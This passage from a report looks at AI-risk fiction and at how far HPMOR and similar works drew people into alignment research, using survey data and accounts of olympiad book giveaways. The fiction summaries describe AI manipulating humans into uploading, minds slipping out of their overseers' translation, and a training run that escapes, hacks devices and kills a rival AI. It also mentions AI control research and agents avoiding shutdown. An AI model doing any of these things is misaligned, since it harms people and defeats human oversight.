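Daniel Cliff, a billionaire who owns the fastest processor in the world, wants to evolve conscious AI on it. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, the best AI researcher he knows. She tells him that evolution is about failure and death, and asks what right they have to inflict suffering. He replies that she would be free to minimise it, which shocks her more. When he says that somebody with worse intentions will do it if he doesn't, she asks how his project would stop theirs, and leaves.

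Cliff hires someone more obliging. Their creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live in a simulated world called Sapphire. When a few thousand of them show promise, Cliff erases ten million others in an instant. Later, to make them develop language, he blights their crops and hangs new food just out of reach, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve.

Egan tells the story from Cliff's point of view, so the reader hears each excuse as he thinks of it. Cliff tells himself that the Phites probably feel no more than ordinary crabs, that the erasures are painless, and that well-fed creatures would stay stupid. When the Phites start talking, he looks through an alphabetical list of their topics and finds that the only entry under G is "Grief". He immediately abolishes death in Sapphire, and soon has to abolish birth too because there isn't enough room.

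Primo, one of the Phites, eventually makes much the same complaint as Dehghani. Primo tells Cliff that the Phites' lives would not have been so hard if he had waited for a better machine. Cliff says he had no choice, because a war is coming and he needs allies.

The argument against Cliff needs only a serious chance that the Phites, his simulated creatures, suffer. A sceptic might object that Egan assumes they can suffer without proving it, and that if software can't feel anything, Cliff has merely deleted some files. But Cliff himself doesn't believe that software can't feel. He guesses that the early Phites feel very little and acts on that guess for years, although they suffer all the harm if he is wrong. A different sceptic might question whether evolution and hunger are the only way to build such minds. Egan shares that doubt, since Dehghani's robots are slowly learning languages from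 adult volunteers, much as babies do.

*Crystal Nights* also deals with supervision. When the Phites learn to improve their own brains, they adopt a new language that Cliff's translators can't follow, even though they can inspect every part of every brain. His staff arrange for about a quarter of the Phites to refuse the improvement so that somebody can still translate. Researchers who try to work out what an AI is thinking from its inner workings have a similar problem.

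Egan's fast-thinking characters depend more on experiments than Yudkowsky's do. The Phites can't deduce the physics of our world by thinking, so Cliff gives them a vacuum chamber with 50,000 movable microscope tips and samples of all the stable elements. They catch up with human particle physics in about a day. Cliff considers buying them time on a telescope, but the Phites think so fast that waiting for it to turn would seem like an eternity to them. Egan's ending, however, gives fast minds at least as much power as Yudkowsky's does. The Phites create a small universe and disappear into it with the processors, and Cliff suffers burns over 60% of his body.

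Dozens of later stories could have come from this one. The critic Karen Burnham, quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee*, thought it covered enough ground for ten stories. She also found Cliff unconvincing as a businessman, because computer geniuses don't usually get rich by keeping their inventions secret.

### Friendship, ponies and a goal met exactly

In *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a novella by a writer called Iceman, the designer states the goal directly and the AI carries it out, whereas Cliff hopes to breed grateful allies and ends up with creatures who want to leave. According to TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The studio's head, an AI expert named Hanna, builds a version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, whose one drive is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI, as readers call her,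 does this by persuading people to let her copy their minds into the game.

CelestAI needs people's consent, but she understands human psychology so well that she can arrange events until almost anybody agrees. People who hold out watch civilisation collapse around them. Her goal covers only human values, so she also takes apart other planets for material, including inhabited ones. The machine is working correctly, but Hanna left things out of its goal, and CelestAI has no reason to add them.

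Readers disagree about whether the novella's outcome is a disaster. TV Tropes reports that some had to be told the story was horror, not a daydream. A post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on the forum of another science fiction series, argues that the humans were absurdly lucky, since most of them survive and get what they value. One LessWrong commenter thought he could live with CelestAI. *Varieties of Doom*, a later essay on AI risk, uses the novella to discuss how people might live alongside a machine that is better than them at everything. CelestAI handles this by designing a separate circle of friends for each person.

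This disagreement is arguably why the story works. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, CelestAI offers people something they might want. A reader can be tempted by her offer and then start to wonder how she would have persuaded a reader who wasn't.

The story's main assumption is that programmers could give a machine a goal in one sentence and that the machine would then pursue it perfectly. Iceman later rejected this in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023). He complained that the theory behind the story was all about systems that maximise a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. He wrote that real systems such as AlphaGo and GPT had no such formula, that none of them were agents in the sense MIRI had meant, and that "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" Companies have since trained their models to act much more independently, but they still don't write a goal into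 the machine as Hanna does.

Other writers have put this dispute into fiction. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the main character is confident that a text predictor is harmless because it has no wants and never learned to gather resources. As the title implies, the danger is supposed to come from the search for the best answer, whether or not the system wants anything. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* is a one-act debate between Doomimir and a sceptic called Simplicia, who, unlike Yudkowsky's aliens, gets to reply. She says that GPT-4 responds to her in a lawful, predictable way and asks why that doesn't count as progress. Doomimir replies that GPT-4 isn't a superintelligence, and that coherent agents will have a reason to avoid being shut down.

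### A training run that escapes

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022 to show that a sudden takeover would need no new scientific discovery. He filled it with links to machine learning papers. The chapter headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", and most of the damage happens in the first week.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook needs another experiment to satisfy a reviewer, so he starts a training run for a system called HQU and goes out to the bars of San Francisco. The run is small enough to avoid the rules on reporting large ones. Overnight, HQU forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy that wants to make paperclips, and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy.

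That is enough, because the imagined reward is so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary work earns HQU a reward of 100, while seizing control of its own reward would be worth a billion. At a probability of 0.001%, the second option has an expected value of

0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

HQU begins to favour actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and then treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy. It breaks into a badly made website and copies itself out. By the end of the week, it has stolen cryptocurrency, rented computers around the world and infected a billion devices.

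A government laboratory has a safer AI, whose parts communicate only in language that people can check, which also makes it slow. When it finally tells its overseers to shut everything down, they start a second run to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the safer AI with hacked drones. Branwen keeps returning to the researcher, who is arguing on Twitter and hasn't noticed anything. The story is frightening because hardly anybody in it does anything that would seem reckless in an ordinary office.

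Branwen also answers readers who believe such a machine couldn't really think. He spends a paragraph agreeing that its plans and actions are fake, then adds in brackets that the deaths are real.

A stronger objection is that *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* gives no clear reason why HQU would calculate the largest reward it can imagine and risk everything to get it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward in the past, which need not produce a system that reasons this way. In the LessWrong discussion of the story, a reader who knew many of the cited papers couldn't work out how HQU was built. Its designers use an evolutionary search, which discards enormous numbers of trial systems. The reader asked why slightly simpler systems hadn't already taken over if each trial system could be as capable as Clippy.

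Another commenter called the links a "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which a speaker gives too many weak arguments for anyone to answer. Commenters also argued about MuZero, a game-playing program that Branwen cites when he says HQU learns to search ahead by itself. A critic pointed out that MuZero's designers had built the search in. A defender replied that MuZero's neural network learns to predict the results of that search, so the network may learn to do some searching internally. The critic agreed this was possible but wanted evidence, such as the network beating people at Go without the built-in search.

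The charge of Gish galloping seems unfair, since the links mostly support successive steps of one argument, as another commenter said. But they support the steps separately. The plot depends on the parts working together as HQU, and no paper shows that they would.

### Earlier science fiction and evidence of influence

Under his story, Branwen lists other fiction about sudden leaps in intelligence. People in or near the field wrote some of it, including "That Alien Message" and "Tinker", which is by Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest is older. In R. A. Lafferty's "Slow Tuesday Night", people make and lose several fortunes in an evening. In Ted Chiang's "Understand", an experimental drug makes a man steadily more intelligent. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", people ask larger and larger computers whether the universe must run down, and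 trillions of years pass before there is an answer.

Lafferty, Chiang and Asimov imagine what superhuman speed or intelligence would be like and care little how it comes about. Branwen wants readers to believe that the next training run could produce it. His story can therefore be wrong in ways that Asimov's can't, and it will probably become dated sooner, as Iceman's did. Egan knows the technical arguments as well as any of them but makes fun of people who expect a war between artificial gods. In *Crystal Nights*, even Cliff's chief programmer turns out to have thought the war was a fantasy and to have worked for Cliff because the pay was extremely good.

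People in the field still refer to *That Alien Message*. Dozens of later posts link to it, including a 2018 post on Andrew Critch's advice about taking AI risk seriously and a 2025 post on AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is working against its overseers. In 2024 Arthur Frost adapted it into a video, *That Alien Message The Animation*, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script.

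These links don't show that the story recruited anybody. No alignment researcher seems to have said publicly that one of these stories brought them into the field or changed what they worked on, and technical papers seem to cite the stories rarely, if at all. In the smaller reactions on record, one reader thought Branwen's concrete examples were worth a lot for building intuition, and another finally read *Friendship is Optimal* because Iceman had left a joke about it in the comments.

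## How many researchers came through fiction and games

Some alignment researchers credit HPMOR with bringing them into the field, which is not true of the short stories or *Universal Paperclips*. Alex Turner, one of the clearest cases, read HPMOR, then the Sequences, and then moved into alignment research. He later proved theorems about when a machine that pursues its goal as well as possible will tend to seek power, a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. Sonia Joseph came to AI research from HPMOR in much the same way.

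Fiction still leads some new readers towards the field. In *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025), a LessWrong thread where newcomers introduce themselves, one wrote that they had learned about the forum from HPMOR. They had recently given up a religion and were starting a university group for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Because this is activism, the newcomer wouldn't yet count as a researcher.

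Scott Alexander's evidence is second-hand but covers more people. In 2025 he reported that he still meets bright MIT students working on AI safety who admit in private that HPMOR brought them to it, but give a more respectable reason in public. He didn't say how many he had met, and because his readers overlap heavily with LessWrong's, he will meet more of them than most people would. But if such embarrassment is common, people who describe their careers under their own names will under-report HPMOR's influence.

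### LessWrong's censuses

LessWrong users have surveyed the forum in most years since 2009. Anyone can take part, and one question is how the respondent found the forum. Of the 1,636 people who took part in 2013, about a quarter had come through HPMOR, and 55.7% had read every chapter Yudkowsky had posted by then. So at least roughly 30% had read all of those chapters but had found LessWrong some other way. A researcher who loves HPMOR may therefore have started reading it long after finding the forum.

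The share who came through HPMOR has changed little since then. *2022 Survey Results* puts it at 28.8%, and HPMOR was also the largest single source in the next two censuses.

| Census | Answered the question | Came through HPMOR | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 177 | 51 | 28.8% | 23–36% |
| 2023 | 523 | 149 | 28.5% | 25–33% |
| 2024 | 260 | 57 | 21.9% | 17–27% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample. The respondents weren't randomly selected from LessWrong's users, and people who like the forum enough to fill in a long questionnaire are probably over-represented. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 2023 and 2024 about one time in twenty. The organiser also advertised the 2024 census less, so a different mix of people may have answered.

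Some of these respondents found the forum while the story was still running and never left. To check for this, the organiser looked in 2023 at only those who had been in the community for five years or less, and 21.5% of them had come through HPMOR. In 2024 the organiser looked at only the 42 people who had arrived within the past year. Eight had come through HPMOR, nearly ten years after its last chapter, and nine through links on Alexander's blogs. The group is too small for a precise estimate (the 95% interval for HPMOR's share runs from 10% to 33%), but the book was clearly still bringing people in.

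About 1% of respondents have chosen other fiction in censuses that listed it as an answer. The organiser suggested that *Friendship is Optimal* and *The Metropolitan Man* bring in so few people because neither is as famous among fans as HPMOR, or because their authors never told readers where to go next. Yudkowsky had posted HPMOR under the pen name "Less Wrong", so anyone who searched for the author found the forum. No game appears among the listed answers. The organiser mentioned a viral video game that trains good thinking only as a possible future route.

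Many people who find LessWrong do not become alignment researchers. In 2023, 15.6% of respondents worked in AI or were studying it. If the same share held for the 149 who had come through HPMOR, about 23 of them were in AI. That category covers all AI work, including making systems more powerful, so the number in alignment was probably smaller.

LessWrong has meanwhile become a much less common way into effective altruism. In the movement's own survey, 39.1% of respondents in 2014 had been introduced to effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source, but in 2024 the share was below 10%. The 2014 figure was probably too high, because the organisers of the early surveys advertised them on LessWrong. Even so, HPMOR now leads readers to a forum that brings in a smaller share of the movement than it used to.

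### The 217 people Open Philanthropy asked

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much of effective altruism and AI safety, surveyed a group closer to the researchers this report covers. It was interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future from dangers such as advanced AI and engineered pandemics. The organisers asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity and several other areas to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their attention since mid-2017. They invited 242 people, offering each $200, and 217 (about 90%) replied.

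Few surveys get such a high response rate, so people who refused can't have distorted the results much. The selection of invitees is a bigger worry, because advisers could only recommend people they had heard of. The organisers also noticed that invitees on the edge of their social network seemed a little less likely to reply.

Respondents told their own stories before they saw any list of possible influences. One of the organisers then read every answer and recorded how the person had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, mostly rationality and Bostrom's work on threats to human survival. Most people had one source recorded, but about 15% had two or three because they had found several at around the same time or couldn't remember which came first.

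Open Philanthropy used HPMOR to explain a difficult case in assigning credit. If a friend casually recommended the story and the respondent loved it, read all of it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, the organiser would credit HPMOR rather than the friend. The organiser reasoned that anyone could have made the recommendation, but no other story could have replaced HPMOR, and admitted that this distinction might be ill-advised and inconsistent. The distinction affects many cases, since another person played some part in 36% of first contacts.

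Sorted this way, a somewhat larger share of the respondents had come through HPMOR than in the 2020 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran for the whole movement with about ten times as many respondents. This is weak evidence that the story was especially good at finding people with promising careers, because the two surveys asked in different ways. The EA Survey had a fixed list of answers without HPMOR on it, so HPMOR readers were counted under LessWrong. Rethink Priorities could identify them only if they had mentioned the story in a comment box, and some surely hadn't. The organiser at Open Philanthropy was also comparing two charts by eye.

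A sample of 217 can't measure a small share precisely. About 4% of respondents, or nine people, first met the ideas in a school or university class, and the 95% interval for that figure is roughly 2% to 8%. For a source that introduced 10% of respondents to the ideas, the interval would be about 7% to 15%. Chance could easily explain part of the gap between the two surveys.

The timing probably helped HPMOR. The median respondent first came across the ideas in 2015, the year the story ended, at age 20, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger. But the survey missed most people who were already well established by 2017, including people the earliest chapters had brought to MIRI's workshops.

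These respondents weren't all alignment researchers either. Many worked on pandemics or on building up the EA movement, and a substantial fraction hadn't yet decided between several kinds of work. Berg, who has surveyed alignment researchers about whether the rapid progress of AI is acceptable, objected to a comparison with data on effective altruists because they are a far wider group. The same problem arises here. A technical story full of experiments and puzzles may well have influenced a larger share of alignment researchers than of people who work on pandemics, but a survey that pools the two groups can't give the figure for alignment researchers alone.

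For games, the survey's open questions are more useful than its lists. Respondents could name anything that had increased the good they expected to do, and they gave 867 answers for the most important factors. Open Philanthropy looked for influences that many people named but the organisers hadn't thought of, and found none. The closest was *Wait But Why*, a blog that had published a long post on superintelligence, but it was important to only a few respondents. If *Universal Paperclips* had changed many of these careers, it should have appeared in the answers. However, the game had been out for only three years, and respondents typically took two to four years to go from first hearing of the ideas to being noticed by an adviser. The survey makes a large early effect unlikely, but it would have missed a teenager who played the game in 2017 and began a doctorate in 2021.

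### Credit for books and blogs

The source that introduced somebody to a field may not be the one that kept them in it. Open Philanthropy therefore also listed 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism, and asked how each had affected the respondent's ability to do good. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with the same numbers below zero for harm. If a respondent chose several answers for one item, the organisers took the average. Someone who thought that a book had helped but had also slightly hindered them would give it

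(3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 point

The organisers added up the points and compared the totals with several other measures, such as how often people named an item among their top three. Across these measures, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and local groups and online forums 10–20%. When the organisers also counted conversations with particular people, the share for written works fell to about 15%.

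These figures cover all kinds of writing, most of it nonfiction. Yudkowsky's writing was among the seven influences that did best on nearly every measure, along with Bostrom's and the philosopher Peter Singer's. The organisers asked respondents to keep LessWrong separate from "the Sequences" and Yudkowsky's other writing, so HPMOR was presumably counted with his essays. A reader who went from the story to the essays might not be able to divide the credit between them anyway. No item on the list got more than 10% of the points, so HPMOR's share must have been smaller than that.

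Respondents weren't very consistent. When the organisers looked closely at 50 of them, about 20% had named one organisation, work or forum as a top factor in their lives and then, a few pages later, ranked a different one above it. Open Philanthropy suspected that people asked whether something helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. This would inflate the reported influence of a funny novel read at 15 more than that of a careers website.

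Respondents also disliked rationalist organisations and writing more often than the other items, and more often felt harmed by them. The organisers put 10 of the 34 items in this group. Some of the 10 still had high total scores, and a few were popular with nearly everyone. Open Philanthropy chose not to publish the low scores, partly to avoid damaging the organisations concerned, so it is unclear whether HPMOR's readers were among those who responded negatively.

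### People who closed the book

Harm of this kind is probably worse than the survey suggests. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose described the results as mainly data about success stories. The sample could include people who were partly repelled, but those who were completely repelled would never have been invited. The LessWrong census has the same gap, because someone who disliked Harry enough to avoid his admirers is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire on their forum.

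Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story brings 100 people into a field and puts off 40 who would otherwise have joined. The field has gained 60 people, but a survey of its members finds 100 who credit the story and nobody who blames it. The published surveys don't estimate how many people were really put off. The harsher criticism of the book suggests that such people may exist, but most of those critics were never likely to work on AI.

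Faulty memory also makes the answers less reliable. When respondents were asked the best age to have first heard about these ideas, the average answer was 16, and three people said at birth. Open Philanthropy warned that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to their present beliefs than they really were. Respondents may also overrate whatever is easiest to remember, such as a story that took weeks to read and made them cry, and forget a lecture or a link that mattered just as much.

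Embarrassment has the opposite effect, making people less likely to report fiction or games. Open Philanthropy knew who its respondents were and was a major funder of their field, so some may have preferred to mention Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, much as Alexander's students preferred to give him a respectable answer in public. There is no good way to tell whether this offsets the effect of vivid memories.

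### Readers who would have come anyway

Even a perfect count of arrivals would not show what HPMOR had added to the field, because some readers would have found alignment without it. A counterfactual recruit is a person who would not have. The number of them is

counterfactual recruits = arrivals × chance that an arrival would not have come otherwise

Any estimate of the second factor is largely guesswork, though there are a few clues. At least 13 of Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents had discovered two parts of the movement independently, for example LessWrong and a charity evaluator, and only later learned they were connected. The organisers hadn't asked about this and thought the true number was much higher. People like these had a second way into the movement, as did many readers whose friends recommended HPMOR, since a friend who knew the story could have recommended the essays too.

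The essays offered another way into the field, but only to people willing to read them, and some readers, like Jeff Kaufman, had already given up on them. Whether someone would have entered the field without the fiction also depends on the year. In 2011 a mathematics student could easily have gone through university without hearing of alignment, and the Harry Potter story HPMOR might have been the only place they would ever have come across it, even indirectly. A student who starts today will have seen AI company executives warn about the danger on the news. People who came through HPMOR later are therefore much more likely to be people who would have come anyway.

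The table below applies the formula to a field of 1,100 people, about its size in 2025. For arrivals, the low assumption is a guess that 3% came through HPMOR. The high assumption is 22%, the share in LessWrong's 2024 census. This is almost certainly too high for the whole field, because everyone who took the census was already interested in LessWrong.

| | 10% would not have come otherwise | 50% would not have come otherwise |
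|---|---|---|
| **3% came through HPMOR (33 people)** | 3 recruits | 17 recruits |
| **22% came through HPMOR (242 people)** | 24 recruits | 121 recruits |

The number of researchers who came through fiction and games could be anywhere from 3 to 121, and better surveys of people entering the field would remove only part of the uncertainty. The highest figure would be 11% of the field, a large share for one piece of fan fiction. Even three extra researchers would have been a noticeable addition in 2011.

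The formula leaves out the effect of people arriving earlier than they otherwise would have. Suppose that the other 121 arrivals in the most generous case would all have found alignment without HPMOR, but three years later on average. None of them would be a counterfactual recruit, but the field would still have gained 363 years of work. The formula also omits the people whom recruits later bring in. That could be important because many first contacts involve another person, although in Open Philanthropy's survey no single person had introduced more than two respondents.

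### Alexander's few billion dollars

Alexander valued the recruits' time at the rates that the big AI companies pay for talent, and concluded that HPMOR had probably brought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor". He was joking at his own expense, since he had once doubted that writing the story was a sensible use of Yudkowsky's time, but the figure can be checked roughly against the table.

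Take "a few billion" to mean $3 billion, and use the most generous count of 121 counterfactual recruits:

$3 billion ÷ 121 ≈ $25 million each

At $1 million a year, each of them would have had to work for 25 years, but Yudkowsky had posted the first chapter only 15 years before Alexander wrote. If Alexander meant everyone who came through the book, the most generous count is 242, and each would have had to work for about 12 years at that rate. Very few people have been in the field that long, because most of its growth is recent.

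He could still reach his total by assuming that a few of the recruits were stars. In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and 30 recruits at that price would be enough. However, most people who work on alignment could not get anywhere near that much. Their labour wasn't free either, since charities and companies paid them salaries. HPMOR provided free recruiting, along with some willingness to work for a charity that paid less than a technology company would have.

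A more cautious estimate would credit each counterfactual recruit with five years of work so far, still valued at $1 million a year. The total then ranges from about $17 million to about $600 million, depending on which figures in the table one uses, before subtracting anything for salaries or for people the book put off. Alexander's figure looks at least five times too high, but his underlying point doesn't depend on a total in the billions. HPMOR mainly took a few years of one writer's time, much of it spare time, and three researchers who would otherwise have done something else might well have been worth that.

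## Giving the book to olympiad winners

In 2015 Yudkowsky said that HPMOR could recruit contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and his admirers later tried to give them copies. In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin applied for $28,000 to hand out printed copies as prizes at two olympiads. Mikhail Samin had already launched a crowdfunding campaign for a Russian edition, and from 2022 he offered spare copies to olympiad winners. People have confused the two projects, but in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR* (2025), Samin denies any connection with the 2019 money.

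### The $28,000 for prizes

Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. According to *April 2019* (2019), the fund's official record of the round, its managers recommended the grant, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had the final say, had not yet decided when a private donor paid instead. Even so, critics have since called the money a grant from the fund.

The organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in St Petersburg had agreed to give out the books. About 650 contestants would get one, at roughly $43 a copy, and Yagudin hoped to add a leaflet from CFAR about effective altruism and rationality.

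Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the recommendation, also worked on LessWrong. He reported that a substantial number of the community's top people had joined after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR, including some of the fund's managers and some of that round's grant recipients. (Alex Turner, who received $30,000 towards his doctoral work, is presumably one of those recipients.) Habryka thought the story let readers follow scientific reasoning from inside a character's head, and that being able to solve its mysteries in advance got them used to treating the world as something they could understand.

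He then argued that olympiad contestants were the right readers. The competitions select strongly for intelligence, and the contestants are young enough that most haven't chosen a university. He had met similar teenagers at SPARC, a summer programme for gifted mathematics students, and found them altruistic and ambitious. Since many contestants are minors, he wanted to avoid putting social pressure on them, and he expected olympiad organisers to have experience protecting them.

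Habryka was least sure about the team. He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He felt comfortable partly because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind the Russian printing. He was apparently wrong about the Russian group, since Samin, who led the printing, says there was no such coordination.

His evidence about readers has a bigger weakness. He had counted successful people who loved the book, but to predict what 650 contestants would do, he needed to know what share of all readers go on to such work. These contestants also wouldn't have picked the book themselves.

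### Objections on cost and evidence

The books accounted for only about 3% of the money the managers recommended in that round, but they caused a long argument on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The most detailed criticism was that the recommendation felt right to its author but lacked the careful analysis effective altruists demand of other charities, and that a newcomer who saw it might reasonably give up on the movement.

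The critic also doubted that the plan would achieve either of its possible aims. If the aim was to bring contestants into effective altruism, several books explain the movement directly and cost much less than $43, and a talk by Peter Singer is free online. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the contestants had just shown they were among the best young reasoners in the world.

Yagudin answered the first point by saying that the olympiad organisers had read HPMOR and were happy to give it as a prize, and that he doubted they would accept a book about effective altruism. He also said he had only asked them whether they would like the books if he could find a sponsor, and hadn't promised them anything.

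On the second point, another defender distinguished olympiad mathematics from clear thinking about large, vague questions. The defender had known students at Oxford who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics or say precisely what they had done. The distinction is fair and explains why a contestant might have something to learn, but it doesn't show that a novel can teach this kind of thinking.

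Habryka replied that grant-makers should support whatever they believe will work best, even when they can't explain all their reasons in a way that convinces strangers. He wanted the contestants to think better, to think about the long-term future, and to have the chance to meet others who did. He also said that recruiting them into effective altruism should not be the aim, and that it would be wrong to try to persuade schoolchildren to join.

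This last reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Habryka's main evidence that the book worked was that people had joined the community after reading it. The contestants might also receive a leaflet about that community. The plan was gentler than handing out a manifesto, but its supporters clearly hoped that some readers would join.

The cost is easier to defend. If just one of the 650 contestants became an alignment researcher because of the book, the researcher would have cost $28,000, slightly less than Turner received that year for part of a doctorate. The required success rate is

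1 ÷ 650 ≈ 0.15%

Nobody in the argument could show whether the real rate was higher or lower than that. The critic also asked whether something cheaper would do better, and showing that the required rate is low doesn't answer that. HPMOR is free online, so the $43 paid for a handsome printed copy and the honour of a prize. Those may well make a teenager more likely to start reading, but nobody had compared the printed book with a card with the web address on it.

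Because of the pandemic, contestants sat the 2020 IMO remotely instead of meeting in St Petersburg. Nobody seems to have published an account of how many books reached contestants or what happened to the rest of the money.

An outside review of the fund, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), didn't settle the matter either. Sempere searched the web for the results of grants from two rounds, including this one. Of the 23 grants he judged, he rated 11 at least as successful as expected and found very little information about six. He kept nearly all the individual ratings private to spare the recipients, and neither of the two he published covers the books. One of those two was for a series of videos about alignment, which he rated more successful than expected because the audience had grown so much. But he added that the videos' value probably depended on whether they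 produced researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, which was hard to measure. The value of a book probably depends on the same effects, which are also hard to measure.

### The Russian edition

Samin launched his campaign in 2018, and by his account it raised more than any other Russian crowdfunding campaign. It paid for 21,000 copies, each a set of three hardbacks of about 630 pages. About 11,000 went to backers. He couldn't sell the rest because of copyright, and he had promised to spend the backers' money on books and postage.

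In December 2022 he began offering the remaining copies to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. He was in some hurry because a new Russian law against mentioning gay and transgender people in books had made HPMOR's legal future uncertain. Within weeks he had sent out 400 copies. By August 2024 he had sent out 1,400, and public libraries had received over 1,000 more.

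In January 2025 he reported that about 1,500 current and former students had received the book as olympiad winners, including more than 60 medallists of the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Around 15,000 copies had been distributed in total, including 2,126 sent to libraries, and 6,000 were left. He asked on the forums for ideas about where to give out the rest, and people suggested chess tournaments, medical students and hotel bedside tables.

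The printing was already paid for, and Samin put delivery at about $5 a copy, so reaching 1,500 winners would have cost around $7,500. By then his team had also spent about 2.2 million roubles (roughly $22,000) of its own money on postage to winners and libraries and on other books, including *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's introduction to the alignment problem. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, Samin advised against copying the scheme by printing books for random people, which he thought was probably a poor use of money. He also warned that Rowling now limits printed fan fiction to 25 copies.

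Unlike the contestants in Yagudin's plan, the Russian winners had to ask for the book. Many had first seen praise for it from well-known science writers and critics, and some had already read it online. Giving the book only to students who ask avoids wasting copies on people who don't want them, but it makes the project's effect harder to judge, because a student who has already read HPMOR and wants a hardback may have been influenced by the story but not by the gift.

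Olympiad medallists disagreed about the scheme. One said that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of the reason they had entered AI safety, and thought the plan extremely reasonable. Another doubted that medallists were such a useful audience, and saw no value in giving the story to potential alignment researchers. A third commenter said that finding talented people and steering them towards a cause sounded like a "cult tactic". Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and then decide for themselves whether to work on it.

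He also claimed that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety came to it through HPMOR. He called this anecdotal, and he is more likely than most to meet people who came to the field that way. But if the claim is even roughly right, the story has mattered more in Russian than in English.

### Ten out of ten

In May 2026 Samin published the winners' opinions of the book in a short LessWrong post, *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR? Our data*. Reportedly, more than half of them gave it 10 out of 10.

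How much that means depends on how many people answered. If 1,000 of 1,500 recipients had rated the book and 550 had given it full marks, that would be over a third of all recipients. If only 100 had rated it and 55 had given it full marks, it would be under 4%. As with the LessWrong census, people who disliked the book are less likely to have answered. The scores would probably have been high in any case, because everybody had requested a copy.

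The ratings count against one commenter's criticism that most recipients either never opened the book or read it only for amusement. At least some clearly read it and loved it, although they may have read it only for amusement.

A reader can love HPMOR and still become a chemist. To work in alignment, they must also find out that the field exists, decide that the problem is real, learn the technical material, and get one of a small number of jobs, most of them abroad.

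Samin's team also asks for feedback too early. They ask a while after the books arrive, when many readers are still at school or university, and a career change might not be visible for another five years.

### Nobody to write to the readers

Samin originally planned that winners would read the story and pass it to friends, and that emails would then introduce them to career advice and effective altruism. In January 2025 he wrote that the emails had hardly begun. He had the readers' addresses but no time to use them, and the other Russian speakers in the movement were busy. The only message sent had advertised the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, to some of the readers still at school, and a couple of them became fellows.

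He asked for a Russian-speaking volunteer who understood the risks from AI to go through the list of medallists, write to the promising ones and offer them a call. He thought this would do slightly more good than most technical alignment research the volunteer could do instead.

English-speaking readers had chosen the story themselves, and Yudkowsky's notes and other fans could lead them to the field. Russian readers could turn to a volunteer translation of the Sequences and to Kocherga, a rationalist meeting place in Moscow. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2019 that Kocherga was attracting roughly 100 people a week, and by 2021 it had moved its events online. But a winner who received a parcel from Samin had to find all this without a personal invitation. The war that began in 2022 made contact with organisations abroad harder, and Russian residents could no longer even send them donations.

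The 2019 plan had the opposite problem. Habryka favoured mathematics contestants partly because SPARC and its European counterpart could welcome anyone the book inspired. But the olympiads would hand out the prizes, and Samin doubted that the plan's organisers could contact the readers afterwards.

Samin's team has since written to about 1,700 winners who had received HPMOR, offering them Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Russian. That book is openly about AI, but the team is still offering winners a book rather than a conversation with a researcher. The team admits that the long-term effect is hard to measure.

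### A study that could measure the effect

The spare copies would make an experiment fairly cheap. An organiser could randomly divide new olympiad winners who had never been offered HPMOR into three groups. The first would get no offer for now, the second would be offered the book, and the third would get the same offer followed by an email about alignment and a call with a researcher. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the offer, and comparing the second and third would measure that of the follow-up.

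The organiser should compare everyone in each group, including winners who turned the book down. Comparing only those who accepted with the group that got no offer would confuse the book's effect with the enthusiasm of people who ask for it. Some winners who got no offer would find the story online anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one, so a questionnaire should ask all three groups whether they had read it. It should also ask what they think of people who work on AI safety, in case the book had put some readers off.

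Careers are the outcome that matters, but very few people enter alignment research. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. The shares below are guesses.

| Outcome | Share in one group | Share in the other | People needed in each group |
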